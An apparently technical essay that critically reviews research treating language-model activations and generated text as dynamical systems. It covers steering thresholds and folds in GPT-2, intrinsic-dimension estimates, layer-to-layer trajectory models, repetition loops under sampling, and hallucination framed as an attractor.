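An amateur with no background in machine learning ran the GPT-2 experiment mentioned earlier. It uses the prompt "The temperature was 98.", where the full stop could be a decimal point. GPT-2 Small assigns a total probability of 0.883 to digits as the next token. The amateur subtracted the average activation at decimal points from the average at ends of sentences, using four examples of each, and added multiples of the result to the activation at layer 3.

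The amateur interprets the outcome as a fold, where one stable state meets an unstable one and disappears, and as a cusp, where two lines of folds meet. Catastrophe theory makes several predictions about such points:

| Prediction | Result in GPT-2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A smooth change causes a sudden jump | The probability of a digit was 0.878 at strength 20 and 0.001 at strength 30 | Met, but a steep curve would give the same result |
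| Only a few directions matter | None of 100 random pushes of the same size caused the jump | Met, but any feature direction would give the same result |
| A second control moves the jump | The threshold ranged from 13 to 30 across six prompts | Partly met, because the second control has no measured value |
| Near a fold, the state changes with the square root of the distance from it | The fitted exponents were about 0.45 and 0.57 in two sizes of GPT-2, against a predicted 0.5 | Suggestive |
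| Two stable states exist at the same setting | No test | Unknown |
| The return jump occurs at a different setting | No test | Unknown |
| On the far side of the cusp, the jump becomes a gradual change | No test | Unknown |

Softmax alone doesn't explain the jump, because the gap between the logits stayed almost flat up to strength 19 and then changed about 70 times faster between 20 and 25. The amateur reports similar results in Pythia-160M. Ambiguous words such as "bat" and "bank" did not show the same clean switch, which fits the gradual commitment that Pandey and colleagues found for such words.

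Turning a decimal point into the end of a sentence took an average push of 24, while the reverse took 100. The amateur infers that the sentence-ending basin is deeper, but the two averages come from different prompts, and any steep curve can have a threshold that lies closer to one prompt than to another. The push needed at the last layer was about four times that at layer 3. We would expect this without basins too, because fewer layers remain to amplify the push.

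Calling this a fold has a more basic problem. The push displaces the activation once, and the remaining layers run as usual. In the two-well example, this pushes the ball over the hilltop but leaves both wells in place. Even if GPT-2 had two perfect basins, this experiment would have found the border between them, not a fold.

Thom's theorem also doesn't strictly apply, because it concerns resting states on a smooth landscape. GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, each with its own weights, and need not move activations downhill. The amateur concedes this but is wrong to argue that the theorem still constrains the form of a sharp transition, because such a transition need not involve resting states.

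### Why a sharp jump is not enough

A single steep curve can reproduce most of the GPT-2 result. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(s − 25)), where s is the strength of the push, falls from 0.993 at s = 20 to 0.007 at s = 30. But it has only one value at each strength, so reducing the push retraces the same curve. A group of MLP neurons that switches off within a narrow range could make the logits follow such a curve.

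Two stable states require feedback that is strong enough. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) gives a simple example from models that send each token to one of several sub-networks, called experts. Let y be the preference for one of two experts. It fades at rate γ, while feedback of strength a reinforces it, and T is a temperature. A simple equation with this behaviour is

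dy/dt = −γy + a tanh(y/2T) + h

where h is an outside push towards one expert. Two stable states exist only if a is greater than 2γT and h is small. Set γ and T to 1, so that the critical value of a is 2. At a = 1.9, there is one resting state, but near the balance point it moves 20 times as far as h does. At a = 2.1 and h = 0, the preference can rest at about −0.78 or +0.78, and it switches sides only when h passes about 0.015 in the opposite direction. In a single upward sweep of h, both systems would show a steep rise.

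When h is swept back down, the preference retraces its path at a = 1.9, but at a = 2.1 it jumps back at a different value of h than on the way up, which is called hysteresis. *Threshold Networks* (2026) explains that a cusp can mark this change from a gradual, reversible response to an abrupt one with hysteresis. Hysteresis would be much stronger evidence than a steep curve because it means the outcome at a given setting depends on the system's history, which can't happen if each setting has only one outcome.

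A sweep through separate forward passes can't show hysteresis, because each pass starts afresh. A given prompt and push produce the same result whether the previous push was larger or smaller. To look for two stable states in an ordinary model, a researcher would have to hold the prompt fixed, start the activation from many points that don't all lie on one line, and check whether the later layers bring them close to just two outcomes. In a looped model such as Huginn, the researcher could test for hysteresis directly by changing the prompt's representation in small steps and starting each run from the previous run's final state.

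A change in the text that lasts after a push ends isn't enough to show that the model has two stable states, because generation also depends on the text already written. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) attributes the persistence of some behaviours to that text rather than to such states inside the model.

Jones gives the stronger kind of evidence for the loop that feeds a blend of tokens back into Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The model repeats "is it" in one of the two coexisting orbits mentioned earlier, and begins paragraph after paragraph with "The existence" in the other. Jones also followed a repeating six-step orbit while varying the steering strength. The orbit was stable up to a strength of 0.072992, where it met an unstable orbit at a fold. The unstable branch led back to a second fold at 0.072793 and then to another stable orbit. Both stable orbits existed between 0.072907 and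 0.072992. Jones then varied the temperature as well and found the cusp.

The theory also predicted that, just past a fold, the state should linger where the stable orbit used to be, as the ball does on the nearly flat ground left by a vanished well. A steep curve would not imply this delay. Before running the tests, Jones used the model's derivatives to calculate how long the state would linger near four folds. One version of the forecast was correct to within one pass around the orbit in 42 of 48 cases. The loop can pass these tests because it applies the same rule repeatedly, unlike a single run through the layers.

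## How many dimensions the activations occupy

The attractor account also claims that activations follow a few low-dimensional paths. But researchers' estimates of the dimension range from about ten to several hundred, for models whose activations have 1,000 to 4,000 entries. Many of these estimates measure different things.

Activations can occupy few dimensions without forming a smooth surface. Two wires soldered into a cross, for example, are one-dimensional but don't form a smooth curve where they meet. Even if activations do form a smooth curve, the model's computation might not depend on it, because it's possible that no later layer uses it.

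### Why the measures disagree

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a cloud of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction in which it varies most, and so on. The researcher counts how many directions are needed to capture a chosen share of the variance, such as 90%. This count is the dimension of the flat subspace that those directions span.

Nearest-neighbour methods allow for curvature. If we double the radius of a small ball around a point, it holds about twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a sheet and 2ᵈ times as many in d dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, give the standard estimator at a point as

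d = [ (1/(k−1)) Σᵢ log(T_k/Tᵢ) ]⁻¹

where Tᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour and i runs from 1 to k − 1. Many studies of language models use a variant called GRIDE, which compares the distance to one neighbour with the distance to the neighbour twice as far down the list. The ratio is about 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line but only 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.035 in twenty. High estimates therefore rest on very small differences between distances.

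The fraction C(r) of pairs of points closer together than r grows like rᵈ, where d is the correlation dimension, so d is the slope of log C(r) against log r. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to check its main estimator.

The spiral spring from earlier, a helix, also shows how the estimated dimension depends on scale. Suppose its wire winds ten times around a tube of radius 1, with a total height of 2.45, so that neighbouring turns are 0.245 apart. Each of three perpendicular directions then holds about a third of the variance, so principal component analysis gives three dimensions. A nearest-neighbour or correlation estimate at a radius of 0.1 covers a single strand and gives one. As the radius doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the ball around a point takes in neighbouring turns and the number of points inside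 it roughly quadruples, so the estimate is two, as for the surface of the tube. At the smallest radii, noise makes the wire look three-dimensional. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, therefore look for a range of scales over which the estimate stays steady.

### Lines of Thought

In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied statistically how activations change from layer to layer. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into 50-token fragments, ignoring sentence boundaries, and ran between 3,000 and 14,000 of them through GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per activation. For each fragment, they recorded the last token's activation after every layer.

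The paths of a thousand fragments, plotted along three main directions, form a bundle that follows a similar curved route, with modest individual spread. Sarfati and colleagues computed the singular vectors of the cloud of points at each layer. These vectors resemble principal components but describe variation from the origin instead of from the average. They turn slightly from one layer to the next, and the spread along them falls by several orders of magnitude from the first to the last.

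Sarfati and colleagues tested how many directions matter by keeping only an activation's first K components after every layer and comparing the resulting next-token probabilities with the originals. As they reduced K, the error grew slowly until K reached about 256, where it was about 10% of the typical difference between predictions for unrelated fragments. The 256 directions change with depth, and between the first layer and the last they sweep through the whole space, so the researchers describe the paths as lying on a curved manifold of about 256 dimensions.

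That number could be too high, because it counts the dimensions of a flat space at each layer, and the activations could lie on a curved surface inside that space with far fewer dimensions. It could also be too low, because the erased directions may matter more than the average error suggests. A feature that adds 10 to an activation in one fragment out of a thousand contributes a variance of only 0.1, so this method would tend to erase it, even if it determines the next token in that fragment.

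Sarfati and colleagues then predicted an activation at layer t + τ from its position at layer t:

x(t+τ) = R(t+τ) Λ(t,τ) R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w(t,τ)

R(t)ᵀ expresses the activation in the singular vectors of layer t. Λ stretches each coordinate by the ratio of the later singular value to the earlier one, σᵢ(t+τ)/σᵢ(t), and R(t+τ) turns the result onto the later layer's vectors. The remainder w behaves like Gaussian noise with the same variance in every direction, αe^(λ(t+τ)), where α is about 0.64 and λ about 0.18. The variance therefore grows by about 20% per layer. GPT-2's layers involve no chance, so the noise stands for whatever the average motion leaves out. In continuous form, the equation becomes

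dx = (ṘRᵀ + RṠRᵀ)x dt + √(αλe^(λt)) dW

where dots mean rates of change with depth, S is the diagonal matrix of the logarithms of the singular values, and dW is random noise. The first term is a linear drift.

The equation reproduces the real clouds well. Sarfati and colleagues extrapolated from layers 12 to 18 as far as layer 21 and trained a linear classifier to tell real from extrapolated activations. It was 46% to 61% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Controls suggest that training produces the pattern. With random weights, the paths were straight and nearly parallel, and the noise no longer followed the formula. When only layers 13 to 24 had random weights, activations moved around near their layer 12 positions. Activations from sequences of random tokens followed a similar path to those from real text, but a flat boundary separated the two at every layer.

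All the models deviated from the formula in the first few layers. The formula also worked for Llama 2 7B, but Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models had unexpectedly large errors at the last layer. Sarfati and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning caused these errors. Normalisation could also be the cause, because Schulte and Rügamer found that a final normalisation step drastically changes the last recorded layer in similar models. Sarfati and colleagues say they left this step out for GPT-2.

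### A cloud is not a prediction

Much of the agreement between real and extrapolated clouds follows from how the equation is built. The activations of all fragments at layer t form a matrix that can be factored as UΣVᵀ, where U contains the left singular vectors, Σ contains the singular values, and V gives each fragment's position in the cloud. Without the noise, the equation turns this matrix into U′Σ′Vᵀ, while the real activations at the later layer are U′Σ′V′ᵀ. The two clouds therefore have exactly the same spread around the origin in every direction, whatever the layers in between did, and differ only in the positions of individual fragments.

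But each fragment's position in the cloud determines its next token. If we swapped the activations of a prompt about the capital of France with those of a prompt about the weather, both predictions would probably be wrong, but a linear classifier that compares clouds couldn't detect the swap because the cloud would be unchanged.

The noise formula also suggests that the equation quickly becomes inaccurate for individual fragments. The noise variance depends on the layer being predicted but not on the number of layers in between, so predicting layer 20 from layer 19 is about as inaccurate as from layer 10. This is odd, since each layer only adds to the existing activation. The continuous version of the equation, whose noise builds up from zero, produces only about a sixth of the measured variance over one layer.

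Sarfati and colleagues suggest that a prompt's meaning lies in how its path varies around the common one. Quemy's study of depth flow similarly found that part of the apparent noise was the token's identity. The equation compactly describes where GPT-2 sends a typical fragment, but it doesn't explain why the model ranks "all" above "the".

### The rise and fall through the layers

Nearest-neighbour estimates are much lower than 256. Cheng and colleagues measured five models with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, including Llama 3 8B and Pythia 6.9B. They used the last token's activation from 20-token sequences taken from books, Wikipedia and a general text collection. The estimates were in the tens and peaked partway through the layers. In four of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT 6.7B it ran from about layer 17 to layer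 23. The peak emerged only during training, and shuffling the words of the corpora largely removed it.

At the peak in dimension, sentence length became harder for a simple classifier to recover from the activations, while classifiers for word order and plausible meaning came close to their best accuracy. Accuracy on film-review sentiment and toxicity also levelled off there. Across combinations of model and corpus, an earlier peak was associated with better next-word prediction (rank correlation 0.65), though five models provide few independent data points. Cheng and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the high dimension causes any of this.

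The profile only partly fits the attractor account. If layers steadily pulled activations into a few stable states, we would expect the dimension to fall with depth. It does fall after the peak, but the attractor account does not obviously explain the earlier rise.

Later studies found similar profiles. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, estimated that the activations of six models with up to 1.5 billion weights occupy 1–3% of the available dimensions. Domenichelli and colleagues estimated a separate dimension around each text, using its 1,000 nearest neighbours among 15,000 reference texts. On average the dimension rose towards the middle layers of Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Apertus, then fell or levelled off. In the middle layers, a profile of 46 properties, such as sentence length, pronouns and verb structure, predicted 44–55% of the variation in dimension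 between texts. However, each neighbourhood included a fifteenth of the reference texts, which is not very local, and Domenichelli and colleagues caution that a stable estimate need not be local.

In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) split the dimension profile by part of speech in four models. Dimension rose and fell earlier for function words, such as "the" and "of", than for content words. In Llama 3.2 3B, it peaked first for prepositions, at layer 4. A classifier given only such geometric measurements from all four models separated function words from content words with 88% accuracy, compared with 59% after shuffling. Vallisa and colleagues suggest that a model expands a function word's representation to allow for the grammatical structures the word could enter, then compresses it once the relation is settled.

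Vocabulary size may explain why nouns have a higher dimension than prepositions, since texts contain thousands of different nouns but few different prepositions. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) shows that this difference alone can distort the comparison. In 10,000 samples from Qwen3-8B, nouns had a higher dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer. When both classes had 25 different words with 400 samples each, prepositions had the higher dimension.

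The reversal depends on how many samples each word has relative to the number of neighbours the estimator uses. Activations for the same word usually cluster together. The first comparison had about four samples per noun and over 200 per preposition, and the estimator used 128 neighbours. A preposition's neighbours could all be the same word in other contexts, while most of a noun's neighbours had to be other nouns. The estimate therefore measured how one word varies with context for prepositions, and how different words are arranged for nouns. With N samples, n different words and k neighbours, the switch between these two measurements begins at n = N/k.

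Osman and colleagues found the middle peak on both sides of this switch, which suggests that the peak is real. But near the output, activations of the same word cluster less tightly, so an estimate close to the switch can change from one quantity to the other partway through the network, which produces a second, spurious peak. The smaller late peak that Cheng and colleagues saw could have a similar cause.

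### What a rising estimate measures

Schulte and Rügamer object that the true dimension can't rise through the layers at all. They define the dimension at a point x as

d(x) = lim log μ(B(x,r)) / log r, as r shrinks to 0

where μ(B(x,r)) is the probability that an activation lies within distance r of x. A network's layers are almost always Lipschitz, meaning that they never stretch distances by more than some fixed factor. Such a map can crumple a sheet but can't turn it into a solid block, so d(x) can only stay the same or fall. For language models the conclusion is starker. There are only finitely many prompts of a given length, so their activations are isolated points and the dimension is zero at every layer.

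These proofs concern radii that shrink to zero, but the estimators use the distances between actual prompts, where the estimated dimension can rise. For example, winding a straight wire into the helix above without stretching it raises the estimate at a radius of about 0.5 from one to two. The measured rise is therefore probably a real change in how the activations are arranged, but the estimate is not the number of coordinates needed to locate them.

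Schulte and Rügamer also looked for the cause of the rise, and found that distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts in the early layers of three models. If the two distances that GRIDE compares are 1 and 2, the estimated dimension is one. Adding 10 to both raises it to about eight. The estimates also closely followed the entropy of the variance across straight directions, which is high when many directions share the variance evenly. (The exponential of this entropy is the effective rank used earlier for Jacobians.) The middle peak may therefore show that variance spreads over more directions, which fits the directions account at least as well as the curved one.

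### Whether the points form a smooth surface

In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested smoothness directly, but only for the input embeddings, before the first layer. For each token, they counted the other tokens within a ball of growing radius around it and plotted the count against the radius on logarithmic scales. On a manifold that doesn't bend too sharply, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the manifold's dimension, so a significant change of slope is evidence against a manifold.

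They also tested a looser structure, the fibre bundle, which attaches a small extra space to every point of a simpler one. A thick rope is an example, since it looks three-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from a distance. For a fibre bundle, the slope can fall as the ball grows but cannot rise.

| Model | Tokens | Reject a manifold | Reject a fibre bundle (smaller / larger radii) | Median dimension (smaller / larger radii) |
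|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 | 389 / 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 | 4,096 / 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 | 48 / 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 | 108 / 5 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the test. Strictly, a single failure is enough to rule out a smooth manifold, and passing is not evidence for one. Robinson and colleagues also point out that the estimated dimension varies between tokens. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but in GPT-2 a quarter of the tokens have an estimated dimension of 20 or less at the smaller radii, and another quarter have 531 or more.

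The test's main weakness is that the slope can change even on a perfectly smooth shape. The helix's slope rises from one to two once the ball reaches the next turn. Only changes at radii below the "reach", which for the helix is about half the gap between turns, should count as evidence against smoothness. Robinson and colleagues estimated the reach by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. They acknowledge that if the true reach is smaller, the tokens could lie on a smooth but sharply curved surface.

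Robinson and colleagues argue that such irregularities can carry through to the output and make answers unstable. Their theorem covers "generic" transformers, which may not include trained ones, and they leave experiments on the answers to future work. Mabrok responds by assuming a smooth manifold only after the embedding layer. But his low dimension estimates don't establish smoothness, as the soldered wires show.

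A more cautious remedy is to stop assuming that the activations lie on a single surface. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that each small neighbourhood lies near one or a few manifolds. A stratified space joins pieces of different dimensions, like a two-dimensional flag on a one-dimensional pole. These looser assumptions fit the variation between tokens better but are harder to refute, because enough small pieces will fit any finite set of points.

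### When a few directions dominate

Measuring dimension by variance can also make activations look simpler than they are. Mingjie Sun and colleagues reported in 2024 that a few entries in a model's activations can be as much as 100,000 times larger than others. If one of 1,024 entries has a standard deviation of 100 and the rest have 1, the large entry accounts for 91% of the variance. Counting the dimensions needed to explain 90% of the variance then gives one, even if the model uses all the other entries. Rescaling every entry to the same variance can make the activations look more complex than they are, because it gives full weight to entries the model may not use.

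Sarfati and colleagues left the largest singular value out of their plot "for clarity". All their activations lie at a similar distance along the corresponding direction, so this value mostly reflects how far the activations as a group have moved from the origin, rather than how fragments differ.

A low-dimensional summary can also leave out much of the variance. In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) recorded the final layer's activation at the end of each sentence while eight models reasoned through problems. Forty principal components captured only about half the variance. They chose forty to make their model practical, and say that the process isn't necessarily confined to those directions.

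Some dimension counts depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Parallel analysis shuffles each coordinate separately across the data and keeps the components whose variance exceeds that of the shuffled data. Suppose a cloud of points has a variance of 3 along one axis and 1 along the other, with no correlation. Shuffling leaves the covariance unchanged on average, so neither component is expected to exceed its shuffled counterpart. If the axes are rotated by 45°, both coordinates have a variance of 2. The shuffled data then have a variance of about 2 in every direction, so the component with variance 3 is kept.

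Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, rotated the activations of language models in this way and adjusted the weights so that the outputs stayed the same. In one control, the number of components changed in 1,141 of 1,200 cases, even though the variances of the principal components stayed the same. Rotation does not change variance shares or nearest-neighbour estimates, because it preserves variances and distances.

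### Testing whether the model uses the dimensions

Sarfati and colleagues erased components after every layer, which tests whether the model depends on the directions that remain. It doesn't test whether the activations lie on a curved surface, because the erasure keeps everything within the 256 directions, on the surface or off it. To test for a surface, a researcher has to move an activation along it, move the activation equally far off it, and compare the effects on the output. The experiments on character counts and weekdays described earlier come closest to this, but they deal with one known quantity at a time.

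A nonlinear bottleneck could extend the test to ordinary text. A researcher would train a small network to compress each middle-layer activation into d numbers and rebuild it, then run the remaining layers on the rebuilt version. If the model's predictions stayed nearly the same with d near 20, the nearest-neighbour estimates would be close to the number of coordinates the model needs. If preserving the predictions took hundreds of numbers, the low estimates would describe how the prompts are spaced rather than how many coordinates the model needs. The researcher would also need to check each prompt's prediction separately, because a good average could hide failures on prompts that depend on rare features, which contribute little variance.

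## Whether generated text falls into attractors

Generation can continue for thousands of tokens, so researchers can observe a model's long-run behavior, which a single pass through the layers may be too short to show. Small models often end up repeating themselves.

### Repetition loops

Farid had GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M continue 40 prompts for 320 tokens, always taking the most likely next token. For each model, 37 of the 40 texts ended in a loop, typically 22 or 23 tokens long.

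If the program samples tokens at a positive temperature instead, the text can leave the loop at any step by drawing a different token. Suppose there is only one serious rival, and its logit is lower than the repeated token's by a gap Δ. The softmax formula then gives the chance of leaving at that step as

1 / (1 + exp(Δ/T))

With a gap of 4, this probability is 1 in 56 at a temperature of 1 and 1 in 2,982 at a temperature of 0.5. If the loop has only one such weak point, it lasts about 56 cycles on average at the higher temperature and nearly 3,000 at the lower one.

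Real vocabularies contain many more rivals. Suppose another 50,000 tokens each trail by 12. At T = 1 they raise the chance of leaving to about 1 in 4, but at T = 0.5 they make almost no difference. At low temperatures only the closest rivals matter, and the chance of leaving during one cycle approaches

m exp(−Δ/T)

where Δ is now the smallest gap anywhere in the loop and m is the number of rivals at that gap. The Arrhenius law for chemical reactions has the same form, with Δ as the energy barrier that molecules must cross. When Farid inferred the barrier from how escape depends on temperature, the result typically differed from the measured gap by 6 or 7%.

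The law follows from the softmax alone, so this agreement isn't evidence of an attractor. It would equally describe the chance that a model reciting a nursery rhyme gets a word wrong. The better evidence is that the gap grows as the text repeats. In GPT-2, the median smallest gap rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. With only one competing token at T = 0.5, that growth would reduce the chance of leaving the loop from about 1 in 3 per cycle to 1 in 1,400.

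Whether a loop can last forever depends on how the gap keeps growing:

| Growth of the gap | Can the text stay in the loop forever? |
|---|---|
| By a fixed amount per cycle | Yes, with positive probability at any temperature |
| As γ ln c, where c counts the cycles | Only at temperatures below γ |
| Levels off | No, the text eventually leaves |

The middle row shows the counterexample readers gave to Jan K's claim about coin flips. In that case, the chance of leaving the loop at cycle c is proportional to 1/c^(γ/T), so the loop can last forever only if γ/T is above 1. In Farid's data, a curve that levels off fitted most loops best, with a median final gap of 4.2 in GPT-2 and 3.6 in Pythia-160M. A repetition loop is therefore metastable under plain sampling, meaning that it can persist for a long time but eventually ends.

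A loop can still last until the text ends. A typical GPT-2 loop has an even chance of surviving one cycle at a temperature of 0.67, and the same chance of surviving 1,024 cycles at 0.40. Larger models seem to have deeper wells, since the final gap rose from 3.0 in a Pythia model with 70 million weights to 4.8 in one with 1 billion.

Top-p sampling, a common change to the sampling rule, turns the metastable state into an attractor. It keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their probabilities to reach p, and discards the rest. With one alternative token at a gap of 4 and T = 1, the repeated token has a probability of 98.2%. At p = 0.9, top-p sampling therefore discards the alternative, and the text can't leave the loop as long as the gaps stay that large. So whether a loop is an attractor depends on the sampler as well as the model.

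Raising the temperature prevents loops but soon produces nonsense. By Farid's automatic measures, 82% of GPT-2's texts were coherent at T = 0.8, but fewer than 25% were at 0.6 or 0.9. At a low temperature of 0.2, the small reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B never repeated itself exactly, but on 13 of 18 maths problems it kept rephrasing the same step until it ran out of tokens.

### Why the trap lies in the text

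The weights don't change during generation, and the words in the sixth cycle are the same as in the second. The main difference is that by the sixth cycle the context contains more copies of the phrase. Attention can draw on all of them, and each new copy makes another more likely, so the attractor gets stronger as the phrase repeats.

Farid found that the activations also start to repeat during a loop, but repeated text would produce this anyway. Changing the activation at one position might change one token, but later positions could still attend to the earlier copies of the repeated text. A loop is therefore a property of the whole context, which is the state of the generation dynamics, rather than a stable state of a single activation.

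Farid tried three ways of breaking loops in GPT-2. Raising the temperature whenever a loop began reduced looping texts from 68% to 6% at a starting temperature of 0.3, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive. Deleting the loop and sampling again from its first token removed every exact loop at T = 0.5, but 91% of the texts remained repetitive. With a controller that continually adjusted the temperature, between 21% and 83% of the texts were coherent, which was no real improvement on the 82% at the best fixed temperature. Farid concludes that all three methods change the sampling noise but leave the cause of the repetition in the context. The second result suggests that the repeated copies are only part of that cause. The text before the loop may already invite repetition, or 0.5 may be too low a temperature for GPT-2.

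### Paraphrases and conversations

Because the context grows during generation, it is hard to say that the model has returned to an earlier state. Repeated paraphrasing avoids this problem because each round replaces the text with a new one of similar length. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the model as a function that turns one text into another, and reports that repeated paraphrasing converges on stable cycles instead of continuing to produce new wordings. Farid summarises the result as cycles of period two that appear even with random sampling.

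If the model always gives the same paraphrase of the same text, repeated paraphrasing must eventually cycle, because there are only finitely many texts below a given length and one of them must recur. The interesting findings are that the cycle is so short and that it persists under random sampling.

A model's preferences for certain words could explain the period of two. Suppose a model replaces "commence" with "start", "start" with "begin" and "begin" with "start". A text with any of these words soon alternates between "start" and "begin". If ten words in a sentence alternate this way, each returns to its earlier form after two rounds, so the whole sentence has period two. This would be an attractor, since different starting words lead to the same pair. To show that meanings have attractors, researchers would need to start from many wordings of one statement and check whether they all reach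 the same two sentences.

Conversations between copies of a model can also drift towards similar endings. In 2025, Anthropic described what happened when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other without a task. They usually turned to consciousness, then gratitude and spiritual themes, and often finished with emojis or silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The transcripts show a pattern of behaviour, but they don't establish an attractor in activation space. The context may also reinforce the pattern, since each grateful message makes another more likely and neither speaker brings in anything new.

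Jones starts the feedback loop described earlier with a similar setup, telling the model that it is talking with another AI and has complete freedom. But that loop feeds back one blended token after a fixed prompt, so the orbits Jones proved to exist don't explain how a long conversation develops.

### Wrong answers that persist

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) argues that factual errors are attractors too. Akarlar gave 61 prompts to Qwen2.5-1.5B and sampled 20 continuations of each at a temperature of 0.7. For 27 of the prompts, the model produced at least two correct continuations and at least two false ones. For example, it completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" sometimes with Naypyidaw, which is correct, and sometimes with Yangon.

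The predictions in correct and false runs usually diverged immediately after the first generated token. This would happen in any language model, because the two runs have identical inputs before that token, so their predictions must be identical, and they usually have different text to continue after it. Akarlar, however, treats the divergence as early commitment to a trajectory.

In the more informative experiment, Akarlar used activation patching, replacing the last token's activation in one run with that from another run of the same prompt, then letting the model continue. At the best layer for each direction, activations from false runs turned 87.5% of correct runs false, while activations from correct runs corrected only 33.3% of false runs. Averaged over all 28 layers, the rates were 68.5% and 16.0%. Akarlar concludes that false answers have a deep basin that is easy to enter and hard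 to leave.

Each rate comes from only 24 trials, and repeated measurements varied widely. The same single replacement at layer 20 turned 87.5% of correct runs false in one part of the study and 58.3% in another. The averages over layers are therefore more reliable than the peaks.

Ordinary conditioning on the words already written can explain why errors persist. Once the text contains "Yangon", a model trained on consistent text will go on to describe Yangon, and replacing one activation doesn't delete the word. But this doesn't explain the asymmetry, because a text containing "Naypyidaw" should be just as hard to redirect.

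The model's tendency to give false answers is a simpler explanation. In Akarlar's full results, 55% of the unpatched continuations of the 27 prompts were false and 32% were correct. The prompts used for patching seem to have been even more one-sided, because only 10.4% of fresh continuations were correct. Patching may merely disrupt a run, so that the model in effect draws a new answer with a 10% chance of being correct and an 80% chance of being false. It would then "corrupt" 80% of correct runs and "correct" 10% of false ones, even if neither answer had a basin.

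The scoring could add to the imbalance. When a prompt has a false premise, such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe," a correct continuation has to object to the premise. Almost any disturbance that stops the model from objecting will therefore produce a false continuation.

Putting unrelated activations into the correct runs could distinguish these explanations, but Akarlar used controls only for correction. Activations from correct runs of other prompts corrected 12.5% of false runs, compared with 33.3% for activations from the same prompt. This suggests that the activations carry some information about the particular answer, though with so few trials the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.056). If unrelated activations also turned most of the correct runs false, the asymmetry would reflect disruption and the model's usual preferences. A second test would leave the activations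 alone and replace "Yangon" with "Naypyidaw" in the text. If that reliably corrected the rest of the answer, the text in the context would be what keeps the model on the wrong answer, as in a repetition loop.

Akarlar also found that activations at the end of the prompt predict how often the model will answer falsely, with a correlation of 0.78. But the correlation disappeared among prompts about invented people and theories, and among prompts with false premises. The activations therefore seem to reflect mainly the type of question.

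### Clusters along a text

Zhang, Dong and Li (2025), in *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*, looked for attractors directly in the activations of generated text. They recorded the last layer's activation at each of 100 tokens, and used an algorithm called k-means to divide the activations from a run into groups. Over 1,080 runs of six models, the groups had an average silhouette score of 0.517, and the most common number of groups was four. The score compares a point's average distance a to its own group with its average distance b to the nearest other group:

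(b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and about 0 when they overlap. Zhang and colleagues interpret the positive scores as evidence of attractor basins.

But k-means divides any set of points into groups, and even points without clusters can score well. If points lie evenly along a straight line and we cut the line in half, the average score is about 0.63. Many runs could therefore reach 0.517 just because their activations drift steadily in one direction.

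The score also ignores the order of the points, so it can't show whether the text approached a group and then stayed there. Zhang and colleagues report that real runs scored significantly higher than the same runs in shuffled order. Shuffling should change the score only through small random differences in how k-means starts, so this comparison needs checking. They do describe their attractors as "phenomenological constructs", inferred from behaviour and not derived from the model's weights.

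Zhang and colleagues also lowered the temperature during generation when the distance between successive activations became too large. In one test, this reduced perplexity from 48.5 to 14.6, but over five longer runs the average improvement was only 1.9, with a spread of 3.7. Lower temperatures tend to reduce perplexity anyway, so the method could work even if the model had no attractors.

### Small differences that become different texts

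If generation settled into stable states, small disturbances would fade. Jaca and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. They added tiny random vectors to the prompt's embeddings and always took the most likely next token, so that any difference between runs came from the disturbance.

In about 90% of the pairs of runs, both runs at first produced the same tokens, and the distance between their activations sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the runs quickly separated. The disturbance had remained in the activations without affecting the text until two candidate tokens were so nearly tied that it changed which one was chosen.

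To find out what carried the disturbance forward, Jaca and colleagues limited attention to a fixed number of recent tokens. The two runs never separated with a window of one token, but they separated almost at once with slightly longer windows. At intermediate lengths, the runs often produced enough identical tokens to fill the window before the disturbance could change which token was chosen. The disturbed prompt was then outside the window, so the runs stayed identical. With long windows, the prompt remained inside the window and the runs eventually separated, so here too the context holds the memory of the disturbance.

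Jaca and colleagues describe the separation as a sign of chaos, meaning irregular motion in which tiny differences grow exponentially on average. But they found sudden jumps rather than smooth growth, and they acknowledge that they can't estimate a reliable Lyapunov exponent. One jump isn't enough to show chaos, since two balls on either side of the hilltop in the two-well example also move apart, but both come to rest. If a model always picks the most likely token and reads a window of fixed length, there are only finitely many possible windows, so the text must eventually repeat, although this could take far longer than any real run.

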